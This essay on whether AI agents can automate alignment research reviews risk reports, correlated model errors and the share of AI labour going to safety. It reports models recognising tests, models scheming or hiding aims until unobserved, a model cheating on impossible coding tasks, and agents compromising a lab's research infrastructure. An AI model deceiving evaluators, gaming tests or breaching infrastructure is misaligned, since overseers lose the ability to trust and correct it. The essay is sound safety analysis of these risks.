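Developers already publish assessments of this general kind. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (October 2025) judged that there was a very low, but not fully negligible, risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that substantially contributed to a later catastrophe. Later reports, and outside reviews of them, give some idea of how well people now make these assessments.

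### Indirect evidence

Researchers almost certainly need indirect evidence of how a model would behave with real power, which is the behaviour that matters most, because a direct test would be too dangerous. They instead test the model's honesty, study other models that they have deliberately made misaligned, or look for signs of deception in the model's internal workings. They then have to judge what the results imply about how it would behave with real power.

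Current tests miss some misbehaviour. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on Claude Mythos Preview, explains that the most worrying behaviour in early trials appeared when staff used the model for complex work, not in the company's tests. Anthropic had not known how risky the model was when it first let staff use it. METR (2026), reviewing an earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6, noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed. METR warned that the model may have recognised some of the tests.

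An engineer who tests robots and similar machines thinks part of the problem is easier than Bowkis and colleagues suggest. Engineers can measure how many of the important situations their tests cover, and keep looking for kinds of situation they have overlooked. This might well have helped with Mythos Preview, since Anthropic thinks gaps in the model's training were an important cause of its bad behaviour. But the engineer accepts that wide coverage does not solve the problem of a model behaving differently because someone is testing it.

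### Flawed judgement

Whole scientific fields have made the same mistake for decades. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, an invisible medium that most nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light. Physicists had little evidence for it, but abandoned it only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905. This shows that experts can all be wrong in the same direction, but not how often alignment researchers are. Baig and colleagues found low agreement among experienced safety researchers, but that doesn't rule out shared errors, because people can disagree a great deal and still lean the same way.

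METR found more concrete problems in a second review. Anthropic had argued in February 2026 that Opus 4.6, or any less capable model it had, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a survey of how staff used the model. METR (2026) objected that the survey had too few respondents and overly coarse answer options, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR found the evidence inadequate but agreed with the conclusion, because tests and experience since the model's release supported it.

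In this case, people wrote a weak argument for a conclusion that was probably true, and outsiders with access to unpublished material noticed. Outsiders do not always get the chance to check such arguments. The blogger Zvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust that helps govern Anthropic could have requested an outside review of the company's August report but had not.

There is strong evidence that people misjudge complicated evidence, but it is still unknown how large the errors are in alignment research, or whether they mostly lean towards calling a model safe.

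### Combining ten studies

An assessment can be wrong even if every study behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by AI agents, each with evidence that the next model is not scheming. If all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, an error in that theory could undermine them all.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an assessor starts with even odds that the model is scheming, and the model then passes all ten studies. A scheming model would pass each study half the time, and a model that isn't scheming would always pass.

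If the studies are independent, a scheming model would do this with a probability of (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Because the assessor started with even odds, Bayes' rule gives:

P(scheming | ten passes) = (1/1,024) ÷ (1/1,024 + 1) ≈ 0.1%

Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the studies share a false assumption which blinds them all, so that a scheming model would pass every one. The probability that a scheming model passes all ten rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/1,024), or about 0.101, and the result is:

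P(scheming | ten passes) = 0.101 ÷ (0.101 + 1) ≈ 9%

An assessor who treated the studies as independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 90. The table shows what happens if the agents then run more studies and the model passes them all.

| Studies that the model has passed | Chance that it is scheming |
|---|---|
| Ten independent studies | 0.1% |
| Ten studies that may share the false assumption | 9.2% |
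| A hundred studies that may share it | 9.1% |
| Ten studies that may share it, plus one that does not depend on it | 4.8% |

Ninety more studies of the same kind barely reduce the risk, while one study of a different kind nearly halves it. This is a problem for automated research, because agents can easily produce more studies of the same kind, and a hundred favourable results look much more impressive than eleven. The run of passes should also make the assessor more suspicious of the assumption, raising the chance that it is false from 10 to 18 per cent, because studies that can't detect scheming always produce reassuring results.

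In practice, nobody knows the 10 per cent figure, and studies can depend on one another in complicated ways. If a model learned to influence its own training, every paper that had ruled this out could be wrong at the same time. Investors made a similar mistake before the 2008 financial crisis, when they estimated how likely many mortgages were to fail together using data from years in which house prices had only risen.

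Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing from safety engineering, where specialists map which pieces of evidence depend on which and calculate the combined probability. The map can include only the connections people have noticed. An assessor could also have an agent pick a few key papers, which would be easier to combine, but the assessor would then have to trust the agent's choice.

### Mistakes that models share

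Developers could use different models to check one another's research, but models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models are more likely to make the same errors if both are accurate, or if they share a developer or an underlying design. Better models make fewer mistakes overall, but the mistakes that remain are more likely to be shared by other good models.

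Letting the models vote may not help much. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent. Including weaker models in the vote explains part of the shortfall, but many of the models' mistakes would have cancelled out if they had been unrelated.

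Forecasting is closer to safety assessment, because the forecaster can't yet see the answer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models from different developers on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 1 would mean the errors always moved together. The typical correlation for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research, so the real difference may be smaller.

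The overlap was much weaker in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), where pairs of open models judged whether claims were true and their errors had a correlation of 0.25. The study also judged the same claims with probes, which are simple programs that read a model's internal state. With probes, the share of false claims that both members of a pair judged true fell from 13.3 to 9.1 per cent, but this was because the probes were more accurate. Their errors coincided at least as much as the errors in the models' answers, so looking inside a second model does not guarantee an independent opinion.

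These studies show that models share errors on questions with known answers. They did not test alignment research, and human alignment researchers also share assumptions. The claim that agents' research will be more correlated than people's is still a conjecture, though a likely one if most agents are copies of a single model. Leike accepts that shared errors are a worry, but expects people to keep evaluating the important results for some time and to correct the agents through their instructions. That should work for errors that people can recognise.

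A single fault can also affect several parts of a real assessment. Like OpenAI, Anthropic tries not to grade models' written reasoning in training. But a technical error exposed this reasoning to the programs that score the model in about 8 per cent of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The same error had also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic based its argument that Mythos Preview was unlikely to have dangerous goals partly on monitoring of the model's training and partly on its good experience with earlier models. If the error led all three models to learn to conceal their reasoning, it could have weakened both kinds of evidence. Anthropic doesn't know whether the error had any significant effect.

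Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that Anthropic's safety case did not depend much on reading the models' reasoning. It also argues that the error was easy to find, because a random sample of 100 episodes would have contained about eight faulty ones, and an inspector who knew what to look for would probably have noticed them. Redwood Research expects such errors to become more likely as AI takes over development, because today's models mainly try to do well at whatever someone might check.

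### Why AI mistakes may be harder to find

Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect this besides shared errors. The most important is that developers train agents to produce work that people approve of. On questions people judge badly, this training removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.

Agents may also make mistakes that a person would not. For example, an agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. A reviewer can easily fix that, but may not think to check for it. Agents could also write so many papers that reviewers have to rush, or make arguments that rely on concepts no human understands. If agents also start designing the measures, a hidden flaw in one measure will affect all the research that uses it.

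Current models make many mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues cite mathematical proofs that look compelling but are false, and an Anthropic test with impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time. But people caught these mistakes, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many are still fairly easy to catch. The figures leave out mistakes that nobody has caught, so they can't show how common those are. The claim that AI mistakes are harder to find remains a conjecture without a direct comparison of how often reviewers miss mistakes in AI and human research.

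One reader of the paper thought people would protect themselves by trusting AI research less. They would know that some of it was bad but not which parts, so they would change their minds only a little. Millions of AI papers might then persuade them no more than thousands written by humans. The main problem would be wasted effort, and false confidence would be a smaller one.

This is a good reply, but it depends on how people apply the discount. Suppose the assessor in the example above distrusts AI research so much that they assume a scheming model would pass each study three times in four. Ten passes would leave a 5 per cent chance of scheming, but 30 would leave only about 0.02 per cent. Discounting each study doesn't help for long if agents can keep producing more. The assessor has to limit how much the whole collection can prove, however large it grows. Even then, as the reader noted,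 people who were confident from the start would stay confident.

### Finding out too late

Most sciences make progress despite poor judgement because later results expose earlier mistakes. This works well in physics, where experiments are often decisive, and less well in psychology. Bowkis and colleagues fear it could fail in alignment, because the event that exposes a mistake might be a catastrophe.

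Companies rarely face this problem when they make AI more capable. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* points out that better benchmark scores eventually answer even vague questions, such as whether a research idea is good. If the idea was bad, the company has lost some time and money.

Current safety assessments already depend on what happens after release. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was very low, but wrote that it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. This evidence is valuable because it doesn't depend on artificial tests, but a developer can't have it when deciding whether to release the model.

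Experience with one model can help a developer judge the next if the two are similar. Anthropic gave this argument less weight for Mythos Preview because the model was a bigger advance than usual. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in August Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

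Some evidence clearly arrives only after deployment, but it is much less certain that the first serious mistake would be a catastrophe. If models improve gradually, a misaligned one might cause a minor accident first, and the developer could learn from it. The worst case is a model that behaves well for months because it can't risk getting caught. Anthropic considers this very unlikely for models up to Opus 4.6 because it judges that they are not good enough at keeping secrets.

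### Other fields have the same problem

Carlsmith takes some comfort in the fact that work in fields other than alignment is also hard to judge. A company that wants AI to find cancer treatments or plan its business needs to know whether the AI's ideas are any good. An agent that flatters its users or cheats on a coding task hinders even capability research. Companies therefore have strong commercial reasons to find better ways of judging AI's work, and alignment researchers could use those methods too. The same difficulty might also slow capability research, leaving more time for alignment.

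Carlsmith finds this only partly reassuring. A failed training run wastes money, whereas a serious flaw in a safety case could be disastrous. The solutions may also come too late. Once AI can speed up its own development, companies may put most of their effort into that and turn to biology only when their models are much more dangerous. Finally, conceptual alignment research may be harder to judge than biology or physics.

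Carlsmith's reply works best for experimental alignment research. If agents learn to run reliable experiments in biology, there is good reason to expect they could do so in alignment too. But biologists don't usually have to estimate how a system more capable than themselves will behave before testing it, so progress in biology might not help much with an overall safety assessment.

### Success with today's models

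Leike is optimistic mainly because developers have become better at aligning their models. In early 2025, he had worried that heavy use of reinforcement learning would make models deceptive. But by the end of the year, according to *Alignment is not solved*, Anthropic's models scored much better in automated audits, and OpenAI's and Google's had improved too. Simple fixes often worked. For example, Anthropic found that one set of training data made Claude Opus 4.5 more likely to notice when it was being tested. After Anthropic removed that data, the model noticed tests less often and also behaved better.

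That result is especially useful because it answers the objection that the model behaved well only because it recognised tests. If that were so, the model should have behaved worse once it recognised fewer of them. Leike also relies on several kinds of evidence, including studies of models' internals and the experience of millions of users, so one false assumption is less likely to explain all of it.

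But Leike calls this alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models do. Once they can't, he expects alignment work to feel like improving a score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust. He had already written in 2022, in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, that developers who succeed on easy mode could still fail on hard mode. He hopes that an alignment MVP, whose work people can still follow, would help with hard mode. Bowkis and colleagues would answer that following an argument is not enough if people tend to misjudge arguments of that kind.

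Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, also thinks current models are fairly well aligned, but argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that developers have not yet reached the hard part. They have not had to oversee systems whose work is too complex for people to check. They have seen models that behave well in training for the wrong reasons, but those models were easy to catch because they wrote down their bad intentions.

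Hubinger worries most about training models on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company. Such tasks reward gathering money and influence, and training on them could produce a model that pursues its own long-term goals and pretends to be aligned to protect them. At the start of 2024 he put the chance that this would be a catastrophic problem at 20 to 25 per cent. In November 2025 he still considered it the most serious danger, and thought developers had barely begun to train models this way.

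If Hubinger is right, the improvements that encourage Leike are weak evidence that the same methods will work later. Hubinger still strongly supports automating alignment research, but he thinks people also need to study the hard problems themselves. People will probably still be doing much of the research when those problems arrive, and they may have to solve some of them before they can align an automated researcher. They also need to understand the problems well enough to give it useful feedback, and a race between developers might leave it too little time to solve everything if the problems are left until the end.

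He recommends testing training methods in advance on models that researchers have deliberately made misaligned. Researchers know what is wrong with such a model, so they can see whether a method fixes it. They would still have to judge whether the artificial fault resembles those a more capable model would develop on its own.

### Training agents to judge better

One possible remedy is to train agents on tasks that people can judge and rely on the agents to generalise to tasks that people can't. For instance, an agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it could then design better ones. Bowkis and colleagues object that the agent might learn only how models behave in those particular tests. If the tests are poor measures of honesty, the training may be of little use. People would also need to judge the new tests to find out whether the skill carried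 over, and they lack that ability.

Some people expect agents to develop good judgement after enough training on a wide range of checkable tasks, and point out that models already write well. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can tell good writing from bad and so could train models to write. They are more hopeful that a skill, once learnt, would carry over from training to everyday use, because developers can keep training a model on its real work.

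Carlsmith adds that people often judge work partly by how someone produced it. A detective may believe a detailed alibi because the suspect seems incapable of inventing it, and a scientist trusts a colleague's results partly because the colleague is evidently trying to get them right. The experiments he proposes on easier problems and on models' internals could provide similar evidence about agents. Strong evidence that an agent is trying its best would help a lot, though the agent could still be wrong.

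The other remedy is scalable oversight, such as breaking a hard question into easier ones or holding a debate between AI systems. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing methods could handle an overall safety assessment. One of the smaller questions might be how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about the next real model, and experts could easily disagree about the answer. Breaking up the question still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows whether that holds for alignment research.

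Combining the answers is also a problem. Debate works most naturally when a conclusion follows from a chain of logical steps, because one bad step is enough to refute it. In a safety assessment, each answer is a probability, and the probabilities depend on one another, like those of the ten studies. Checking each study separately could reveal no errors and still lead to a risk estimate of 0.1 per cent when the true figure was 9 per cent.

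Carlsmith similarly doubts that a large team of ordinary online workers could judge new research in string theory, even if someone divided the task into small pieces and AI systems debated each one. Experts might be just as lost judging superhuman research. But the first automated alignment researchers would only need to match top human experts, and Carlsmith expects their work to be substantially easier to judge. Like Carlsmith, Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing such methods on questions with known answers.

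## Whether AI labour would go to alignment, and how much it would speed it up

Agents could do good alignment research and still make little difference, because developers might give nearly all their AI labour to capability research. Most of their human researchers already work on capabilities, which suggests they may divide AI labour the same way. A small share for alignment might be enough if the total amount of AI labour grows fast. The amount of useful research it yields would then depend largely on how long people take to check the agents' work.

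### The argument from current staffing

One critic of bootstrapping argues that developers will probably put little of their AI labour into alignment, because they assign only a small percentage of their many human researchers to it now. If a developer with human-level AI ought to put most of it to work on alignment, the critic says, then it ought to do the same today with its staff, who already have human-level intelligence.

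Competition makes developers less likely to change their priorities later. Some developers say they have to advance capabilities now to keep up with their rivals. The critic expects the first company with human-level AI to have a rival only a few months behind it, so the company can keep using the same excuse until its models are dangerous.

One reply is that a company might sensibly prioritise capabilities now and switch to safety later, because present models are far from being able to take over, while human-level ones would be close. The critic accepts that a perfectly altruistic company might do this, but sees little reason to expect it of any real one. A company that intends to prioritise safety when the choice becomes critical could show this by prioritising it now.

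This seems a reasonable default prediction, and the history of OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge supports it. But developers sometimes move resources quickly. In July 2026, after agents compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the computing power for reinforcement learning on its Astra-class models went to runs that tested safety and security improvements.

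On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on Astra again, because early evidence suggested that the model might have critical hacking abilities. The Astra-class share of the chips fell by a further 59.2 per cent in a week, but the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the loss. OpenAI concludes that restricted computing power "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses". It does not report how much of the new work was alignment research. So limiting one kind of capability work doesn't automatically free resources for alignment, since researchers can use the spare chips to train a different model.

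### Whether a small share could be enough

A reader of the critic's argument replied that the plan may not need most of the AI labour. If a developer always spends 5 per cent of its resources on alignment, and AI multiplies its research labour by 100, alignment also gets 100 times as much labour. The problem becomes harder as models become more capable, but the workforce also becomes larger and more able. Whatever speeds up capability research could speed up alignment research by a similar amount.

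The reader doesn't claim that 5 per cent will be enough. That depends on how quickly each problem gets harder, and more resources would presumably always improve the odds. The reader also thinks that pausing capability work for a few years once AI reaches roughly human level, to concentrate on safety, would help enormously, but calls this unlikely.

Alignment research might even gain more from AI labour than capability research, because capability research may run short of computing power first. In interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five researchers from leading AI companies considered what would happen if 30 digital copies replaced each employee and each copy thought 30 times as fast, for 900 times as much thinking in total. Their answers suggested that computing power for experiments would probably be a bottleneck, because finding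 better algorithms often takes experiments that need a lot of it, however many ideas a company has.

A standard formula from economics shows why this matters:

research output = labour^a × computing power^(1−a)

The exponent a measures how much the work depends on labour. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) treats labour and computing power as about equally important to capability research, so a is ½. If labour grows 100-fold and computing power stays the same, output grows 10-fold. Suppose alignment research depends more on labour, with an a of ¾, a value invented for this example. The same increase in labour would then raise its output about 32-fold, even though its share of the labour had not changed.

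More recent evidence suggests that the bottleneck has not yet arrived. METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious obstacle to capability progress accelerating further over the next year. As Mowshowitz points out, outsiders can't examine the reasoning because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

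The reply also depends on the share staying constant. A developer could keep a promise like OpenAI's 2023 pledge, which covered a fixed amount of computing power, while alignment fell further behind.

### Which research speeds up first

Lermen expects AI to speed up capability research long before it can do much for alignment. In *Why I don’t believe Superalignment will work*, he argues that capability research is easier to specify and to check. He also cites the record of human researchers, who have made rapid progress on capabilities by writing faster code, collecting better data and building better training environments. He sees much less practical progress on prompt injection and on understanding models' internals, and few theoretical breakthroughs about agency. By the time he wrote, AI systems had already helped to speed up matrix multiplication, design chips and generate training data.

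He adds that when AI can help with alignment, it can also help with capabilities. Anthropic or OpenAI might use it carefully, but he expects many other companies to rush ahead.

Capabilities work has clearly sped up, at least at Anthropic. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current, roughly twofold acceleration to AI. The twofold figure is uncertain, as Lorica reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and 1.4 when it included other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers.

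Neither that assessment nor OpenAI's September figures include a comparable estimate for alignment. This may be due as much to a lack of measures as to a lack of progress, since researchers have widely used indices of capability but no agreed index of alignment. One of Lermen's examples is also weaker now, since Anthropic's agents made good progress on prompt injection in a small model in August. And having a score did little to help the agents in Epoch AI's test when they tried to invent a new training method, which is capability research. Lermen is probably right about the general order, but there is a lot of overlap.

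One defender drew the opposite practical conclusion from his claim. If agents will otherwise become useful for alignment too late, the defender argued, that is a reason to start automating alignment research now. It would be a reason to give up only if no amount of effort could make them useful sooner. The defender also thought people worried too much that developers would reuse such work to build more capable models, because developers were already automating capability research as fast as they could.

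This conflicts less than it seems to with Cotton-Barratt's view that there is little need to hurry. Commercial pressure will probably produce agents that can run experiments, but it is less likely to produce good measures of honesty or tools for catching subtle mistakes in safety research, so an early start on those measures and tools would help most.

The defender did not think an early start would be enough, and wanted outsiders to force companies to stop at some point in the process. One idea was a "Responsible Automation Policy", which would slow the move from training a model to deploying it for research inside the company.

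### How checking limits the gain

Another reader of Lermen's essay thought he had underplayed the best objection, which is that automated research still depends on skilled human labour. Developers can train agents to produce research that looks good, but skilled people have to judge whether it is good, both when training the agents and when checking their results. Adding agents doesn't help if there are too few of these people.

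Suppose a researcher needs 300 hours to produce a result by hand and 100 hours to check an agent's version of it. A researcher who only checks can approve three results in the time that one used to take. The developer can't do better than that by running more agents, because the extra results simply wait for a checker. If checking takes a fraction v of the time that the work would take by hand, then:

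maximum speed-up = 1/v

If only a share p of the results is sound, a researcher has to check an average of 1/p results to find a sound one, and the limit falls to p/v.

| Checking time, as a share of the time to do the work by hand | All results sound | Half sound | One in five sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-twentieth | 20 times | 10 times | 4 times |
| One-tenth | 10 times | 5 times | 2 times |
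| One-third | 3 times | 1.5 times | 0.6 times |

In the bottom right-hand corner, people would get more done by doing the research themselves. Even these figures hold only if a checker always recognises a bad result.

The reader guessed that the speed-up was unlikely to be more than threefold, but admitted to not knowing how to calculate it. That guess matches a v of a third if all the work is sound. The reader also thought the plan might slow research down overall if mistakes sometimes got past the checkers. Part of the evidence was that language models made so many hard-to-spot mistakes in proofs that using them often seemed to slow the reader's own work. Computer-checked proofs have made this example dated for mathematics, but no such checker exists for the claim that a model will stay honest once it has real power.

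Wen and colleagues' experience in April 2026 suggests that v is well below a third, since checking their agents' methods took far less time than inventing them would have. But v should include the time the team spent catching unexpected cheating and trying the methods on other data, as well as the time spent reading the methods.

The two accounts can both be right, because they are about different work. Wen and colleagues chose a problem with a score, whereas the reader was thinking of research that experts themselves disagree about. Suppose an alignment team spends 60 per cent of its time on the first kind, where checking takes a twentieth as long as doing the work, and 40 per cent on the second, where it takes four-fifths as long. If all the results are sound, the team needs this fraction of its former time:

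(0.6 × 0.05) + (0.4 × 0.8) = 0.35

It therefore works about 2.9 times as fast. If the first kind needed no checking, the figure would rise only to about 3.1. OpenAI makes the same general point about its own research, saying that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of people's effort and become the important bottlenecks.

Developers can raise the limit by making people faster at checking. The defender who answered Lermen expected large gains from this, for example from probes that flag likely mistakes, just as existing probes help to identify hallucinations. Developers could also have people check only a sample. If people check one result in five, the limit is five times as high, but they miss any mistakes in the other four. That may be acceptable when a later experiment will expose the mistakes, but it is much riskier when the result is an argument that the next model is safe.

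### Why capability research may have passed this limit

Cotra's analysis of METR's findings suggests that capability researchers are already getting much more than a threefold gain. Her estimate has several steps:

1. Overall progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power for training. If AI doubles overall progress by improving only the algorithms, they have to improve more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times.
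2. Better algorithms come from both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to grow by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour still, maybe 10 times.

Cotra calls the last figure very uncertain. It fits informal reports from Anthropic staff, who estimate their own gain at about 12 times, but METR has warned that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

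Under the checking limit, a tenfold gain in labour would be possible only if v were a tenth or less, or if people left much of the work unchecked. Both are plausible for capability research, where benchmarks can automate much of the checking and a mistake usually wastes only time and money.

Alignment research might not need a tenfold gain to keep up, because on Cotra's figures that gain only doubles the overall pace. Tripling the labour would produce only about 1.7 times (√3) as much research if alignment depended on computing power as much as capability research does, and nearly three times as much if it depended almost entirely on labour. The modest limit that the sceptical reader had in mind could therefore leave alignment slightly behind or slightly ahead. This comparison leaves out whether the alignment problem is getting harder faster than models are improving.

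### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI judged by its own measurements that it had built its automated research intern by September 2026. By this it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next target is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

OpenAI's most quoted figure is that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in mid-August. Before June, agents' total running time had been below people's total working time. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, so a day spent on a failed approach counts as much as a day spent solving the problem. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) described the August figure as more than three days of research *output* for each day that people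 worked, which goes further than OpenAI did.

The figure also covers everyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure. A minority account for much of the use. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at OpenAI's customer prices, while the top tenth used more than $7,000. OpenAI warns that research as a whole will probably speed up by less than such numbers rise.

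Task completion rates are more informative. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports on the follow-up that OpenAI published in November. Without human help, agents finished 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on the systems that run trained models. An average speed-up would hide this variation, and people would still have to do or repair the work agents fail at.

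### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind's public statements on automated research are mixed. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) lists "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" as its first finding on the subject. Its second is that AI was automating some components of the work, with people still involved.

*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 29 November 2026) reports an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The article also links self-improvement to the company's faster release schedule.

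These claims may both be true. AI could have become more useful in the weeks between them, and they use different standards. "End-to-end acceleration" means that the whole process from idea to finished model has become faster. The article uses "recursive self-improvement" more loosely, for AI that helps scientists to design, train and debug its successors. Such AI can help greatly with parts of the process before it speeds up the whole. A company also has a reason not to overstate automation in a safety report, since more automation would imply a need for stricter precautions, while its chief has a reason to be generous about AI's contribution in an interview about successful products.

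Neither statement is about alignment research in particular. If the October finding was right, AI was not yet making Google DeepMind's capability research advance much faster than its safety research. If Kavukcuoglu's account more accurately describes the end of the year, that may no longer be true.

### The share given to alignment

The best test of the critic's prediction would be the share of agents or computing power that each developer gives to alignment. OpenAI's September figures do not include this share, because OpenAI puts agents that write code for an honesty test in the same category as agents that write code for a more capable model. The headline figures for Google DeepMind and Anthropic also cover AI research as a whole.

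A developer that published the share of its AI labour going to alignment would need to define alignment carefully. Training on human ratings, for example, makes models both safer and more useful, so a developer could honestly count it as alignment, capability research or half of each. A broad definition might raise the share from 5 to 30 per cent without any agent changing tasks.

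## Tests that would separate a workable plan from talk

A result can settle an argument only if one side expects it much more than the other does. Little of the evidence so far meets this standard. Supporters expected agents to raise scores on well-chosen problems, and so did many critics, who doubt that these are the problems that matter. Better tests exist, and most need no new technology. Some would show whether agents can do alignment research, and others whether developers are serious about it.

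### How far a result should move the odds

Bayes' rule, written in terms of odds, shows how much an outsider should learn from something a developer does:

new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing this if the developer is sincere ÷ chance of seeing it if the developer is only talking)

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a developer is sincere about automating alignment research. The developer then publishes a paper in which its agents succeed at an alignment task. If a sincere developer would publish such a paper with probability 0.9, and an insincere one with probability 0.7 because the work is cheap and pleases customers, the odds of sincerity rise by a factor of about 1.3 (0.9 ÷ 0.7). The outsider's estimate goes from 50 to 56 per cent.

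Suppose instead that the developer publishes figures showing that a substantial share of its computing power goes to alignment, and an auditor confirms them. If the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.05, the odds rise tenfold and the outsider ends at 91 per cent. A sceptic who began at 20 per cent would move to 24 per cent after the paper but to 71 per cent after the audit. Matching the audit would take about nine successful papers, even if each counted as fresh evidence, which is unlikely when the same team and budget produce them all.

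Not publishing an audited share is less informative. On the same numbers, it lowers the probability that a developer is sincere only from 50 per cent to 34, because half of the sincere developers would not publish one either. Secrecy about computing power is therefore not proof of bad faith.

These probabilities are all invented, and a critic would choose different ones from a supporter. But if both wrote theirs down before the result was known, neither could later claim to have expected whatever happened.

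The first four tests in the table are about whether the plan can work, and the last four are about whether developers mean it.

| Test | Result in the plan's or developer's favour | Result in the critics' favour | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain on a production model | Outsiders repeat the work and find a similar gain | The gain vanishes on tests that nobody used to select the method | Partly met: one large gain, measured only by Anthropic |
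| Gain survives later training | The model still behaves well after long training on other tasks | Its old faults return | Not tried in Anthropic's study |
| Finishing recent research projects | Agents do as well as the human team did | Agents give up early or settle on wrong conclusions | Similar tests tried, with poor results |
| Catching planted errors | Reviewers find nearly all the serious ones | Serious errors survive review | Proposed in May 2026, without results |
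| Published share of resources | An audited share holds steady as the company grows | The share shrinks or depends on generous labelling | Not met in the developers' main 2026 figures |
| Named tasks and dates | The developer delivers, or explains why it has not | Dates pass without comment | Partly met |
| Published failures | Failures appear even when they are embarrassing | Only successes appear | Partly met |
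| Stopping condition | The developer stops when stopping is expensive | It rewrites the condition first | Not met |

### A gain that outsiders can reproduce

Anthropic has tested its agents' work on its own large models twice, with no measurable gain in April and a large one in August. Outsiders can repeat some of this research because Wen and colleagues published their April code and Anthropic has released the software that ran the August agents. But the most important run trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, which only Anthropic has. For anyone else to reproduce that result, the company would have to give an outside body, such as a government institute, supervised access to an early model.

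The outsiders would also need a test that had played no part in choosing the method. In the main August experiment, Chen and colleagues picked the leading method with the best held-out score for each fault, then tried it in audits and on larger models. They point out that this left only the audit as a final test. In the Opus 4.8 run, the agent was working to improve its audit score, so the audit could not serve as a final test either. A repeat would need three sets of tests: one on which the agents try to improve their scores, one for choosing among their methods, and one that nobody opens until the end.

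If the gain held up on the third set, it would be hard to argue that agents can only game a score. The result would still provide little evidence about bootstrapping, because the agent in August was almost as capable as the model it trained. The outsiders could learn more by repeating the run with older, weaker agents. If an agent one generation behind closed 60 per cent of the safety gap and an agent three generations behind closed 10 per cent, a developer would have some idea of how small its steps in capability need to be.

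### A gain that lasts

Anthropic did not test whether the August improvements persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Such training can teach a model to cheat if cheating earns rewards.

A developer could test this with three copies of an early model. The first would get the agents' training data, the second the company's usual alignment training, and the third neither. The developer would then put all three through the same long run of reinforcement learning and audit them before and after. Suppose the first copy went from closing 65 per cent of the gap to closing 60 per cent, and the second from 72 to 68. The agents' cheaper method would then have lasted about as well as the usual training. If the first copy fell to 15 per cent while the second hardly changed, the agents had probably taught the model a superficial habit. The third copy would show how much the reinforcement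 learning changes behaviour by itself.

Fading would not make the plan unworkable with today's models, because the agent found its data in only about 60 hours and could repeat the work afterwards. It would be much more serious if a model learned to hide its aims during the later training, because the audit might then show nothing to fix.

### Projects that people have already finished

Testing whether agents can do research that people are bad at judging requires someone who knows the right answer. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two ways to arrange this. Researchers can use tasks that an expert can judge but a non-expert can't, and see whether a method of oversight helps the non-expert judge them. Or they can use research that people completed after the agents' training cutoff, so the answer exists but the agents have never seen it.

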